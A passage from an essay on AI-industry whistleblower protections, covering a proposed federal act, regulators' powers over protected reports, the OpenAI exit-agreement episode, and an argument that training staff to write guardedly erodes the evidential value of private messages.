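Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would cover employees and contractors in every state, and would protect reports of security flaws and of substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security. Workers could report to regulators or Congress. Someone dismissed for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Workers could not sign these rights away. The bill does not appear to have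 passed either chamber. If Congress doesn't enact it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The recipient of a protected report can do more with it than a journalist can do with a leak. An attorney general can demand the rest of the file, question the manager and keep the design of the model confidential in the meantime. A journalist usually has only what the source brings and what the company agrees to say. A 2016 federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but it doesn't protect people who give the same secret to a newspaper.

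But a regulator may do nothing, and some wrongs fit no legal category. In May 2024 Vox published leaked documents about OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. The publicity led OpenAI to drop the threat and release former staff from the promise within days. Even if SB 53 had existed then, it might not have covered a report about the agreements, since they did not themselves threaten a catastrophe.

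### The case for leaving private writing alone

Someone who distrusts AI companies could object to most of this advice. Private messages are useful to courts and the public because people write them without an audience in mind. If safety researchers learn to write every message as if it will be quoted, their messages will become as guarded as press releases. Judge Mehta already had to discount Google's clean record for this reason.

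A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the public could lose evidence of what employees believe. Suppose 30% of employees who fear a catastrophe say so in an unguarded chat, while 3% of the others write something similar, perhaps as a joke. Such a message multiplies by ten the odds that its writer is afraid. Now suppose everyone learns to write for outsiders. Some frightened employees become cautious, so the 30% falls to 20%, and some of the others add a grave sentence to look responsible, so the 3% rises to 10%. The same message then only doubles the odds.

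This objection is strong against advice about tone, especially from the company's lawyers. It is weaker against advice to include numbers, dates and reasons, because those give an investigator more to check. But advice to be precise can easily become advice about tone. In the worked example, a rewrite meant to add precision removed the word "again" and replaced the mention of the managers with a date. A company that teaches its staff to write carefully could test for this by showing an outsider messages from before and after the training and asking which set she learns more from about what went wrong.

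The objection applies much less to publishing methods, giving evaluators access and protecting whistleblowers, because these measures leave private writing as blunt as it was and give outsiders more to compare it with. They also cost a company more than a training course on email, so a company that is free to choose will probably start with the course.
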